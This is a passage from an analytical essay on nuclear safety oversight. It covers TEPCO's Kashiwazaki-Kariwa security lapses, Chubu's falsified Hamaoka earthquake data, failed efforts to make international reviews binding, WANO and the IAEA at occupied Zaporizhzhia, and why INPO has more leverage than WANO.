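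TEPCO had also switched from leasing the security equipment to owning it, partly to save money. It replaced regular maintenance with servicing based on the equipment's condition, but never set up a plan for monitoring that condition, so in practice it repaired things after they broke. The contractor that had looked after the equipment warned that repairs would take longer with fewer people on site, but TEPCO went ahead without examining the warning. TEPCO's Fukushima Daini plant had considered the same change and decided it did not have the resources.

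A good peer reviewer would look for most of this. The NRA criticised TEPCO for not learning from other companies with better practices, from one of its own plants that had avoided the mistake, or from contractors who knew what was wrong. Bodies like WANO and JANSI exist to spread this kind of knowledge, but the NRA's report names neither.

Peer reviewers may not have had much opportunity to notice the security lapses. WANO's teams did not normally cover security. An IAEA team reviewed the plant's operational safety in 2015 and returned in the summer of 2017, according to the cover of the IAEA's *Draft Technical Notes of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission*, but the earliest lapses that the NRA suspected came after that. JANSI should have had a better chance, because its reviews included safety culture. The NRA found that staff gave guards cold looks, contractors deferred to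 TEPCO's employees, and people hesitated to report defects. If JANSI noticed any of this and warned TEPCO, TEPCO still did not fix the problem before the NRA stepped in.

Secrecy helped to hide the failures. TEPCO had limited the decision to buy the equipment to a small group on the grounds that it involved confidential information. Replying to Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the American NRC, the NRA's chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, called the special treatment of security a far-reaching cause of the whole affair. He said some people liked this treatment because it reduced their accountability or hid their incompetence (Fuketa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022, *NRA comments on advisors’ advice/comments received for two issues*). Another commissioner, Shinsuke Yamanaka, admitted that information had failed to flow properly inside the NRA too. Confidentiality in peer review is meant to let people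 speak more freely, but at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa confidentiality also kept the people who understood the problem away from those who could have fixed it.

### How TEPCO got permission to operate again

The NRA told TEPCO to analyse the causes and obtain a third party's assessment. TEPCO set up an outside committee led by a lawyer, Toshihiko Itami. The committee interviewed 29 people, including the company's president, and surveyed about 4,000 staff in the nuclear division, according to TEPCO's *IDカード不正使用および核物質防護設備の機能の一部喪失に関わる改善措置報告書概要* (2021). Philadelphia Electric had turned to INPO for its panel, but TEPCO did not give JANSI that role, possibly because TEPCO's problems concerned security and governance more than running reactors.

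TEPCO submitted its improvement plan in September 2021, and the NRA sent parts of it back. The NRA objected that TEPCO had looked for weaknesses only at head office, among the plant's senior managers and in the security department, not among ordinary plant staff. The utility that ran Peach Bottom had made the opposite mistake and blamed the operators.

The NRA kept the order in force until 27 December 2023, more than two and a half years after issuing it. It gave its reasons in the decision that returned the plant to normal inspection. TEPCO had rebuilt the security equipment, moved some head-office functions close to the plant, and created a monitoring office that reported directly to the president. Contractors could now report problems themselves, and they told the NRA's commissioners that they welcomed the changes. The NRA also concluded that TEPCO could detect a future decline without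 waiting for an inspector, but said it would keep checking, particularly in bad weather.

IAEA security experts visited in March and April 2024, according to a press release carried by Public (2024). The NRA had lifted the order by then, so the experts' advice could not have prompted TEPCO to act.

TEPCO still needed the agreement of Niigata Prefecture, where the plant stands. The governor gave his consent in November 2025, and Unit 6 restarted in January 2026.

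### Falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

The NRA had less success at Hamaoka, Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant. Hamaoka lies in the area where seismologists expect a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough, and Chubu shut it in 2011 at the government's request. Chubu applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015. It had to convince the NRA that its estimate of the strongest shaking the reactors might have to survive was correct.

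The company said it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and picked the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explains that employees actually picked the wave they wanted first, then chose 19 others that made it look average. A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208. The other 17 had too little documentation to judge.

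The committee found that the falsification had begun by 2012, the year Japan replaced its regulator. World Nuclear News reported that insiders raised the matter in 2019 and 2021 and that senior management dismissed their concerns. The NRA's legal powers did not help while it believed the data, and in September 2023 it judged the earthquake estimate "broadly appropriate", according to the minutes of an expert panel in Shizuoka Prefecture.

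A whistleblower's tip changed this and led to months of investigation, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). Chubu disclosed the problem on 5 January 2026. The NRA suspended its review two days later, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* reported. Yamanaka, by then the NRA's chairman, called the data "a fabrication" and "a clear misconduct", according to Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026).

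In September Chubu withdrew its applications and announced the resignations of its president and chairman. In November it submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister and disciplined seven former executives, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). On 1 December Xinhua, citing Japanese media, reported that the NRA's secretariat had given the case the worst of its four ratings. Japanese media expected a penalty before the end of the year.

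At TEPCO, at Peach Bottom and now at Chubu, insiders revealed misconduct that inspectors had missed. The accounts of Hamaoka mention no warning from WANO or JANSI. WANO had decided not to judge plant design, so it was very unlikely to have rechecked seismic calculations. JANSI had direct access to chief executives, and Chubu's was presumably among those at its quarterly meetings. But those meetings could deal only with problems that JANSI had found or that an executive chose to mention.

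The NRA's strength may have contributed to the fraud. Chubu's management had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the application team because the NRA's review was taking so long. The committee thought this pressure might have pushed employees into wrongdoing. TEPCO's staff had hidden cracks for a similar reason. The more a regulator's approval is worth, the more a company can gain by deceiving it. This does not justify a weaker regulator, but a strong one needs some way to hear from insiders whose own managers have dismissed them.

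### The limits of the comparison

Because of the accident, the public also lost trust in the government and the utilities, which is the theme of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021). An operator that mishandled a scandal after 2011 had to fear local residents as well as its regulator. Operators also had to reach agreement with local governments after the NRA had approved a restart. Courts could stop a reactor after it had restarted, as the Hiroshima High Court did with Ikata 3. Even without the NRA's order, Niigata might have kept Kashiwazaki-Kariwa shut for some of the time the order was in force, so the order probably cost TEPCO less than the value of a restart suggests.

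The long shutdowns make it harder still to generalise from Japan. By September 2026, only 15 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident had resumed operation. Tokai 2 won the NRA's approval in 2018, but its owner did not expect to complete the required safety work until December 2026. A company in this position depends on the regulator continually. INPO's members mostly run reactors that already have licences, so the NRC has to take something away from them to exert the same pressure. WANO was also introducing compulsory grades and more frequent reviews in these years, so even a clear improvement in how Japanese companies treated their reviewers would have had several possible causes.

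There is little sign of such an improvement in any case. The best public example of peer review working in Japan after 2012 is still WANO's 2015 visit to Ohi, where managers were willing to listen.

At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa the NRA investigated, diagnosed the problem, kept the plant shut and decided when TEPCO had done enough. This is good evidence that a reluctant operator responds to enforcement, but much weaker evidence that enforcement strengthens peer review. There is no known case of the NRA's power helping a peer reviewer get something it had asked TEPCO for.

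Japan also tested only part of the American arrangement. Its new regulator, the NRA, was strong, but JANSI's published design gave it no way to refer serious findings to the NRA, whereas INPO does refer such findings to the NRC. If JANSI's members had no such referral to fear, they had little reason to treat its advice as an early warning of NRA action, however strong the NRA became.

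## Where governments refused to be bound

After the Fukushima accident, Japan changed its own laws to replace its failed regulator. Other governments discussed whether international inspectors should regularly examine plants in every country, not only where a government invited them. Such inspectors might have put pressure on Japan before 2011, when its own regulator would not.

The discussions ran until 2015 and left most governments with no new legal duties. In 2022 WANO faced a harder problem when Russia seized a Ukrainian nuclear plant from the company that ran it.

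### Amano's proposal for random reviews

Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, opened a ministerial conference on nuclear safety in Vienna in June 2011 with a set of proposals (summarised in IAEA 2011). He wanted every country with nuclear power to agree to regular reviews. He suggested that the agency review perhaps one in ten plants over three years, chosen at random. Every member state would be able to read the reports, and the reviewers would return to make sure that the host had carried out their recommendations.

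At that rate, a plant would have hosted a review about once every thirty years, much less often than under WANO's programme. But a government could not have kept its worst plant off the list, and its neighbours would have learned what the review team found there.

Amano proposed inspecting plants only where governments had consented in advance, so nobody would have to amend a treaty. But a government with something to hide could refuse. WANO's founders had faced the same difficulty with reluctant operators in 1989.

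Even people who wanted stronger international control expected national regulators to enforce it. Pierre Gadonneix, a former head of EDF who chaired the World Energy Council, complained in April 2011 of "too much variance between countries" in how national bodies applied international guidelines. His remedy included independent national authorities with the power to halt a plant (Dalton 2011, *Gadonneix Calls For Stronger ‘Global Governance’ Of Nuclear Industry*).

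### Lacoste's objection

André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear regulator, made the best argument against a supranational authority at a press conference in Paris two weeks before the Vienna meeting. He said that national authorities worked well in most of the major countries, and that national regulation was "probably the only system which effectively enables an authority to close down" a plant (AFP, *Watchdogs urge completion of post-Fukushima checks*, 2011).

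The Peach Bottom case supports his argument. The NRC's order worked because the plant's owner was an American company with an American licence and could not realistically ignore the agency. An international inspector who ordered a plant to close would have to rely on the host government to make the operator obey, and a government willing to do that could have given the order itself.

When someone proposed in 2013 that the nuclear industry copy international aviation rules, Turkish deputy energy minister Hasan Murat Mercan similarly replied that an international body could ground an aircraft but could not halt a nuclear operator, according to the World Energy Council's *Prospects low for international nuclear safety standards* (2013). He overstated the power of international aviation bodies, because grounding aircraft is also up to national authorities.

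But Lacoste was answering a more ambitious proposal than Amano's. Amano wanted the IAEA to inspect plants and circulate the results, which doesn't require the power to close them, a power INPO also lacks. Lacoste's claim also covered only "most of the major countries", and he made it three months after the national system had failed in one of them. As a national regulator, he had an obvious interest in keeping authority at the national level. His argument is a good reason not to expect a world regulator to close plants, but it doesn't justify letting governments refuse a visit.

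### What the action plan contained

The IAEA's report on the conference claimed "broad support" for Amano's proposals. Yet the action plan that member states endorsed in September 2011 dropped random selection and "strongly encouraged" states to host reviews voluntarily. Each country with nuclear plants was to host at least one review of a plant's operations over the following three years, also voluntarily. The agency would publish results only if the country agreed.

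The plan's one review in three years was a substantial commitment for a country with a single plant but a tiny one for a country with many. The United States had 66 nuclear sites, so Amano's example would have meant six or seven reviews there instead of one. The government could also choose which plant the reviewers saw.

Stephen Burns (2012), a former general counsel of the NRC who later became its chairman, defended this outcome in a law review article, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. He conceded that the response might seem modest because governments had stayed within existing agreements, but he called it pragmatic. He argued that the accident had not exposed a gap in the principles of nuclear safety, and that countries needed to apply those principles more vigilantly.

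TEPCO's history partly supports him, because both the company and NISA knew about the tsunami danger and didn't need a new principle to understand that it mattered. But Japan's institutions had lacked vigilance, and a voluntary plan relies on each country to be vigilant on its own.

### Whether anyone checked the results

Amano had also wanted reviewers to make sure that countries acted on the advice they were given. But IAEA officials told GAO, for its sixteen-country study *Nuclear Safety* (2014), that the agency did not systematically track whether host countries carried out its recommendations. GAO pointed out that the IAEA therefore could not fully judge whether its reviews worked.

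GAO recommended that the State Department and the NRC encourage the agency to start tracking. The State Department partly agreed, and the NRC neither agreed nor disagreed. Governments could have made this change without giving up any authority.

The IAEA does check on individual hosts, but only if they invite a team back, so it may learn least about the hosts that have done the least to address its findings. The returning team judges whether the plant has resolved each earlier finding, made satisfactory progress or done too little. TEPCO hosted such a visit at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2017. It is unclear whether the IAEA now keeps the overall record that GAO wanted.

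### The attempt to amend the Convention

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, is the main treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants. Nearly every country with an operating plant belongs to it. It obliges governments to have a regulator and to keep their plants safe, but mostly in general terms. It has no inspectors and no penalties. Every three years, each government submits a report on its own plants and the others question it. Burns described this peer review as an incentive to improve. The method resembles WANO's, except that governments review one another's documents instead of visiting reactors.

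Amano had lost interest in anything stricter by October 2013, when he told the World Energy Council's congress, speaking of binding international standards, "I do not pour my efforts into that because it is ...". Two months later Switzerland nevertheless proposed a binding amendment that would have required countries to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for years. Countries would also have had to use these objectives to find and make suitable improvements at existing plants.

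The part about existing plants mattered most. Before 2011, such a treaty obligation could have pushed Japan to give NISA the power it lacked over old plants, even without an international inspector. But nobody could be sure how much rebuilding the same wording would require, so every country with old reactors faced a potentially large cost.

In 2014 the Convention's members voted to send the proposal to a special diplomatic conference. The United States opposed it. One practical objection was that national parliaments would take years to ratify an amendment, and in the meantime some members would have duties that others did not. The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, could not reach consensus on the amendment, and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

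The declaration kept most of the Swiss objectives as principles. New plants should meet them, and countries should regularly reassess existing plants and promptly make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The members agreed to report on how they were applying the principles, so a government that ignores them will face questions from other governments but will not be in breach of a treaty.

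The members of the European Union went further in 2014, when they adopted a directive that made similar objectives binding and required them to hold a peer review on a technical subject of common concern at least once every six years. They already shared courts and had accepted common rules in many other fields, which suggests that governments will accept compulsory review where they already share a legal system. No such system existed outside Europe, and a treaty on nuclear safety was unlikely to create one.

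The refusals left WANO without a stronger intergovernmental partner, but they did not weaken any existing regulator. Every national authority kept the power to close plants, a power Lacoste had defended.

### The seizure of Zaporizhzhia

Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, is Europe's largest nuclear plant, with six reactors. The Ukrainian state company Energoatom operated it. Both Energoatom and its Russian counterpart, Rosenergoatom, belong to WANO. Some time before Russia's invasion, a WANO team spent two weeks reviewing the plant, including its emergency preparedness. The team included people from operators in Russia, Ukraine, Hungary, Armenia and Iran, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

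Russian forces took control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in early March 2022, and Energoatom's employees kept running it under occupation. In October, President Putin issued a decree transferring the plant to Russian control, but Ukraine called the decree void. World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership* reports that European nuclear regulators agreed with Ukraine, but that Rosenergoatom still set up a subsidiary for the plant.

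The Russian takeover has since become more complete. In December 2025 the plant announced that it had adopted Rosenergoatom's standard structure and that all its employees had passed certification to work under Russian law (Interfax, *Zaporozhye NPP completes transfer of its organizational structure*, 2025). Later that month the Russian regulator, Rostechnadzor, gave the plant a ten-year operating licence for Unit 1, according to Atom Media's *Zaporozhskaya Nuclear Power Plant Receives Rostechnadzor License to Operate Unit 1* (2025).

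### WANO's response

After the invasion, Energoatom's head, Petro Kotin, asked the board of WANO's Paris centre to help stop what he called Russian nuclear terrorism, according to Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia’s nuclear terrorism*. WANO's public statements were milder. It opened a crisis information centre to send members confirmed news about the Ukrainian plants and asked that nobody interfere with the operators' work. It later backed the IAEA's call for a protection zone around Zaporizhzhia and an end to the shelling, and added that the workers' families must be safe too.

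At the general meeting in Prague in October 2022, WANO's governing board drew up a resolution that "every effort" be made to prevent interference with the Zaporizhzhia plant's operator and that no member's plant should become isolated from the industry. The resolution also called on "all parties including WANO staff" to help stabilise the situation, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*.

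The board updated this text in a resolution of September 2024, after Ukrainian troops had entered Russia's Kursk region. WANO now promised "focused support" to the Kursk plant as well as to Zaporizhzhia. The board described military activity near nuclear plants as a direct violation of the principles the IAEA had set out for wartime, which include intact buildings, reliable outside power and staff who can make decisions without undue pressure. It also urged all members to check that they were ready for a war or another disaster.

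In its 2024 text, the board did not say who had seized Zaporizhzhia. It asked "all parties" for restraint and dealt with an occupied plant and a threatened one in the same sentence. This is probably because WANO's regional boards, as well as its governing board, had approved the earlier resolution. Moscow's board was presumably one of them, so the wording had to be acceptable to the Russian operator.

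WANO passed the 2024 text as an ordinary resolution under Britain's Companies Act, because it is legally a company registered in England. Such a resolution can commit WANO's own staff to act, but it places no obligation on an army.

The resolutions also could not get WANO's reviewers into the plant. Ingemar Engkvist, WANO's chief executive in 2022, said he would normally have scheduled a peer review of Zaporizhzhia immediately, but could not send anyone until their safety was assured. He promised to look for other feasible forms of support.

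WANO has found ways to help the plants that Energoatom still controls. International teams stopped visiting them after the pandemic and the invasion, so in 2025 the South Ukraine plant assessed itself by WANO's method. According to Energoatom's *The SUNPP completes self-assessment using WANO methodology* (2025), the assessors came from other Ukrainian plants, included Energoatom employees on loan to WANO's Paris centre, and planned to send the centre their report. The Rivne and Khmelnytskyi plants did the same by the end of the year. Energoatom (2026) then announced that WANO's new performance monitoring would begin at all three plants, but its plans did not include Zaporizhzhia.

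An assessment by colleagues from the same company is weaker than an outside review, but Energoatom sought scrutiny voluntarily during a war.

### From Moscow to Paris

WANO's board did move the Ukrainian operator Energoatom and all its plants, including Zaporizhzhia, from the Moscow regional centre to the Paris centre on 31 March 2022, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The move was quick, but the war was not its only cause. Energoatom had agreed in October 2019 that Paris would carry out all its peer reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*.

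The separate state enterprise that looks after the closed Chernobyl plant followed in July 2022. In *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022), Chornobyl NPP angrily complained that the Moscow centre had never condemned Russia's actions and called this the last argument for leaving. A condemnation was unlikely, since Vasily Aksenov, whom WANO lists as becoming the centre's director in 2015, had been a senior manager at Rosenergoatom.

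The Czech and Hungarian operators now belong to the Paris centre too, according to WANO's *Paris Centre*. The Chernobyl enterprise had listed both countries in Moscow's area, but it is unclear when or why their operators moved.

WANO does not appear to have suspended the Russian operator. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body of mostly Western countries, suspended Russia in April 2022 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*). WANO had resolved not to isolate any member's plant, so it could not say publicly what most of its members could see. World Nuclear News' account of WANO's September 2026 general meeting in Tokyo mentions no further resolution on Ukraine.

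The transfer to Paris also left open which company should receive a review of Zaporizhzhia. WANO admits both owners and operators of plants. Ukraine and the European regulators regard Energoatom as the plant's owner, but a Russian company operates it. If reviewers could return, WANO would have to choose which company to give their report to, and only the Russian company could act on it.

### The IAEA at the plant

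The IAEA got staff into the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant when WANO could not. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, led a team there, and IAEA experts were already stationed at the plant when he briefed the UN Security Council (2022) on 6 September 2022. The agency has rotated staff through the plant ever since.

Unlike WANO, Grossi could negotiate with Presidents Zelensky and Putin as the head of an organisation to which both countries belonged. But he still needed both sides to cooperate. Babel reported that Energoatom at first accused him of trying to legitimise the occupation. In November 2024 Russia's foreign ministry threatened to suspend the mission, according to the Ukrainian outlet Obozrevatel's *Moscow wants to expel the IAEA from Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2024).

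The IAEA's member governments also took sides, which WANO's members had not done. On 15 September 2022 the IAEA's board called on Russia to stop all actions at the plant so that Ukraine could regain control. Twenty-six members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and seven abstained, according to the Polish government's *The IAEA Board of Governors calls upon Russia to cease all actions* (2022). In November the board expressed grave concern about the detention of Ukrainian staff (Euronews, 2022). In the same resolution the IAEA (2022) noted that it recognised no change in the status of any part of Ukraine.

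Russia ignored these votes and kept both the plant and its seat on the IAEA board. Ukraine was still asking for Russia to be suspended from the board in January 2026 (Volokita, 2026, *Ukraine calls for Russia's membership in IAEA board to be suspended*).

The IAEA has been able to report from inside the plant. For example, *Update 201* (2023) describes how the plant had depended for several days on a single outside power line to cool its six reactors. By then it had lost all outside power eight times. The count had reached twelve by January 2026, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. Without inspectors on site, other governments would have had to choose between Russian and Ukrainian accounts of each event.

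Their presence can also serve the occupier. Nuclear Engineering International reported that when Rostechnadzor inspected equipment at Unit 1, the plant's Russian management advertised that IAEA experts had been there to ensure transparency. Energoatom had feared in 2022 that the mission would be used this way. The mission still seems worth having, because its public reports have kept attention on the power lines and the staff, and the agency has not accepted Russia's claim to the plant.

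### Neglect and override

Philadelphia Electric and TEPCO controlled their plants but neglected problems they could have fixed. A reviewer with more leverage could have given their executives a stronger reason to act. Energoatom wanted WANO's help and went on inviting scrutiny at its other plants, but Russia had taken control of the Zaporizhzhia plant, so more pressure on Energoatom would have achieved nothing there.

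Rosenergoatom is a less clear case. It did not order the invasion, and a Russian state company could hardly have refused to carry out a presidential decree. But it set up the organisation that now runs the plant, and its chief executive attended the ceremony for the new licence. WANO could at least have criticised that conduct. Criticism probably would not have returned the plant to Ukraine, since neither the Nuclear Energy Agency's suspension of Russia nor the IAEA board's votes did.

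A strong national regulator would not have helped either. Two regulators claim authority over Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine's has the better legal claim but cannot enforce an order there. Russia's can, but it answers to the government that seized the plant. A world regulator would have needed some way to compel Russia, which has nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council. Zaporizhzhia is therefore poor evidence about why an ordinary company in a peaceful country with a working government might disregard a WANO report.

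Neglect and override can be hard to tell apart, because governments own many of the world's nuclear operators. A state-owned company may postpone repairs because a ministry has refused to fund them, even if its chief executive privately agrees with every finding. WANO's grades and meetings put pressure on the executive, but the ministry controls the money. When WANO's reviewers were alarmed by Chernobyl's Unit 3 in the 1990s, its board bypassed the operator and went to the G-7 governments. Ukraine wanted those governments' money to make the Chernobyl site safe, so it had a reason to listen to them. By the autumn of 2022, many of the same governments had already imposed sanctions on Russia, but Russia had not left the Zaporizhzhia plant.

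## Other explanations for the gap between INPO and WANO

A regulator that could keep reactors shut got results at Peach Bottom and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, but there is no sign that Japan's new regulator made anyone listen more carefully to JANSI or WANO. INPO also has advantages over WANO that have little to do with the NRC. Its members share an insurer that reads its reports, and most have private shareholders. They are few and work under the same national laws in the same language. INPO has had more staff per reactor than WANO and has visited more often. Any of these advantages could explain some of the leverage that Rees thought INPO got from the NRC.

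### Staff, money and frequency

In 2010 INPO had about 400 staff, including people on loan, for the 104 reactors in the United States, according to *Changing Business as Usual*. That is 3.8 people per reactor. WANO had about 170 staff in 2011 for some 430 reactors worldwide, or 0.4 per reactor, roughly a tenth of INPO's figure.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. INPO operates WANO's Atlanta centre, so some of its 400 people were doing WANO's work, and both counts include the American reactors. Without the American reactors, WANO had 170 people for about 326 reactors, or 0.5 per reactor, which is still only about a seventh of INPO's figure. The 0.5 is rough because the Atlanta centre also serves plants outside the United States. Both bodies also borrow many of their reviewers for a few weeks at a time, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 in 2025.

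The gap has narrowed since then. WANO planned to have nearly 400 staff by 2014, or about 0.9 per reactor, though a more recent total for all its offices is hard to find. Dalrymple reported in 2013 that, according to WANO, its Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centres would have to hire people to review every plant every four years. WANO did not mention Atlanta, where INPO already had the staff.

INPO has become slightly smaller. Its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* lists about 305 permanent employees, or 375 including those on loan. Counting the staff on loan, that is still about four people for each of the roughly 95 American reactors. Its budget is about $110 million, which after inflation is worth much less than the $99 million it had in 2010.

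A well-staffed reviewer can check whether the problems it found were fixed. INPO's members expect it to do this, and each of its monitoring leaders watches only about six stations. WANO could hardly have done the same in 2011 with 170 people, so some operators may have set its findings aside simply because nobody came back to check. But INPO kept coming back to Peach Bottom for more than two years while the executives resisted. Extra staff let a reviewer repeat its criticism more often, which doesn't help much if a company's leaders have decided that the criticism is wrong.

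The difference in frequency has almost disappeared. American plants used to have a full INPO evaluation every two years. They now have a WANO peer review, which INPO conducts, about every four years, with a smaller INPO visit in between. These smaller visits have a core team of four, although INPO sends more people to a plant that is doing badly. WANO follows much the same timetable elsewhere. If frequency were the main cause of the gap, WANO should now have nearly as much leverage as INPO. It may have, since most of the evidence that operators disregarded WANO predates its change of timetable.

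Comparing American plants with those INPO reviews abroad could answer much of this question. From Atlanta, INPO works with plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and with some in China, as Gallier reported. These plants get much the same reviewers and methods as American plants, although INPO updates them on their performance once a quarter instead of twice, but they have different regulators, owners and insurance arrangements. If they act on INPO's findings as readily as American plants do, INPO's staff and methods probably explain most of its leverage. Otherwise, the explanation is something about the United States. INPO could make this comparison, but it keeps the results of its reviews confidential.

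### An insurer that reads the reviews

The insurer NEIL is the strongest alternative to the NRC as an explanation for the gap. It charges less to insure plants with good INPO ratings and expects its policyholders to belong to INPO. An insurer can raise a premium without proving that anyone broke a rule, so it can put pressure on a mediocre plant when the NRC has no grounds to act. NEIL also makes suspension from INPO a more serious threat, because a suspended company could lose its insurance.

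INPO and NEIL are more closely linked than in 2010, when NEIL could not take copies of INPO's ratings. According to the NRC's 2026 report, members have now "authorized and instructed" INPO to give NEIL copies of its evaluation reports, which NEIL checks for problems that could affect whether a plant is insurable.

Nuclear operators outside the United States also insure one another. ELINI, a Belgian mutual with members in 17 countries, covers operators' liability for harm to the public. It can ask its members for extra contributions if a claim requires them, according to ELINI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). EMANI, another mutual based in Belgium, can also call on its members for more capital, according to the rating agency AM Best. A careful operator in Finland may therefore have to help pay for a careless operator's accident in another country.

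But neither mutual is known to use WANO's membership or reviews as NEIL uses INPO's. ELINI sends its own experts to examine sites, and since 2012 it has used their surveys to set each member's contribution. Assuratome, a French nuclear insurance pool, also has its own engineers, whose reports help set the terms of its policies. Assuratome's *Engineering* describes their visits as distinct from WANO's and "performed for insurance purposes only". Insurers outside the United States can thus tie their prices to safety, but ignoring WANO does not by itself seem to cost an operator anything.

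WANO's members could change this without any government's help by authorising WANO to send reports to their insurers. The effect would depend on how much money was involved. ELINI collected about €31 million from all its members in 2025, a small fraction of what TEPCO stood to gain each year by restarting two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Operators also buy other insurance, but a discount on premiums would still be small compared with the cost of a long shutdown. Losing cover altogether would be a much more serious threat.

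In the United States, the regulator strengthens that threat. The NRC requires operators to insure their plants against accident damage, so an owner can't go without cover. If an insurer in a country with a weak regulator made a reluctant operator act on a peer review, that would show that insurance can work without a strong regulator. No such case appears to be public. Even at Peach Bottom, NEIL is not known to have acted before the NRC did.

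*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that only one of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. This suggests that some companies look to the regulator before deciding how seriously to take INPO, as Rees would expect.

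Insurers also refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, so the start-ups may find INPO harder to avoid once they need insurance. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less. If insurers got these companies to follow INPO's advice while the NRC was inspecting less, that would come close to the missing case. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026).

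### A small group under one set of laws

INPO's president could gather the heads of all 26 American nuclear utilities in one room. WANO had 120 members by 2013, spread across many countries. In a small industry, an executive with a bad grade will keep meeting the people who heard about it, and may need to borrow staff from them or ask them for a job. The American utilities are also similar enough for their grades to be compared. *Changing Business as Usual* noted that they run a small number of known reactor designs at fixed sites. It predicted that oil companies would find it harder to copy INPO because they were more varied, had more trade secrets and worried about antitrust law.

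Because INPO works in one country, it can also draw on the authority of a single regulator. An independent board examines American plants' training programmes with INPO's help and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC accepts that the standards the board upholds meet the agency's training rule. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. WANO would have to make a similar arrangement with each national regulator.

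National laws can hinder peer review across borders. INPO's policy is to give WANO its main guidance documents and event reports, but INPO says increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what it can share. Zhou and colleagues found that Japan, China and South Korea all take part in WANO's reviews but differ in how they apply what they learn. They attributed this to differences in regulators' independence and openness, reactor types, and politics.

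But a small group of similar companies is not enough. American utilities had a common language and a common regulator before 1979, and each still operated in isolation. Japan has fewer nuclear companies than the United States, and JANSI planned for their chief executives to meet four times a year. Yet Chubu's employees falsified earthquake data for years, and none of the other companies is known to have noticed.

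### Owners who can dismiss their managers

Many of WANO's members belong to governments, which may often be less willing than private owners to act on its reports. Peach Bottom's executives lost their jobs after INPO wrote to a board of directors that answered to private shareholders. Shareholders lose money when a badly run reactor stops, so directors have a financial reason to replace a manager who ignores good advice. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A minister in charge of a state-owned operator may have appointed its head for political reasons and may be able to cover the losses from the budget.

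TEPCO's history counts against this explanation, because both its private and state owners tolerated serious neglect. It was a private company when it put off protecting Fukushima Daiichi against a large tsunami. The Japanese state took control of it in 2012, and it later let security lapse at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Chubu is private, and its leaders resigned only after the regulator had investigated.

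The United States also has a state-owned operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that runs Browns Ferry and, like every other American nuclear utility, belongs to INPO. If INPO's leverage required private ownership, INPO should have noticeably more trouble with the Authority than with other members, but outsiders cannot compare their grades to check. There seems to be no published study of whether private operators act on peer reviews more readily than state-owned ones.

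### Evidence from other industries

Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, is close to a test of peer pressure alone. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989, partly because of the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

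Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and the association held meetings where leading companies could press the laggards. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, the association did not expel anyone for failing to meet the codes.

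King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. They then predicted each plant's total from its size and line of business and subtracted the prediction from the actual figure, so a positive result meant that a plant was dirtier than similar plants. They averaged these scores for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how much the company improved from one year to the next.

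Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for every lasting difference between companies. This test is stricter, but it could use only the few companies that joined or left after the programme began. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme did no measurable good than that it did harm.

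The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members of Responsible Care could truthfully report great progress. Anyone who looked only at members would have concluded that the programme worked. The Deepwater Horizon commission did call it a success, and attributed this largely to peer pressure.

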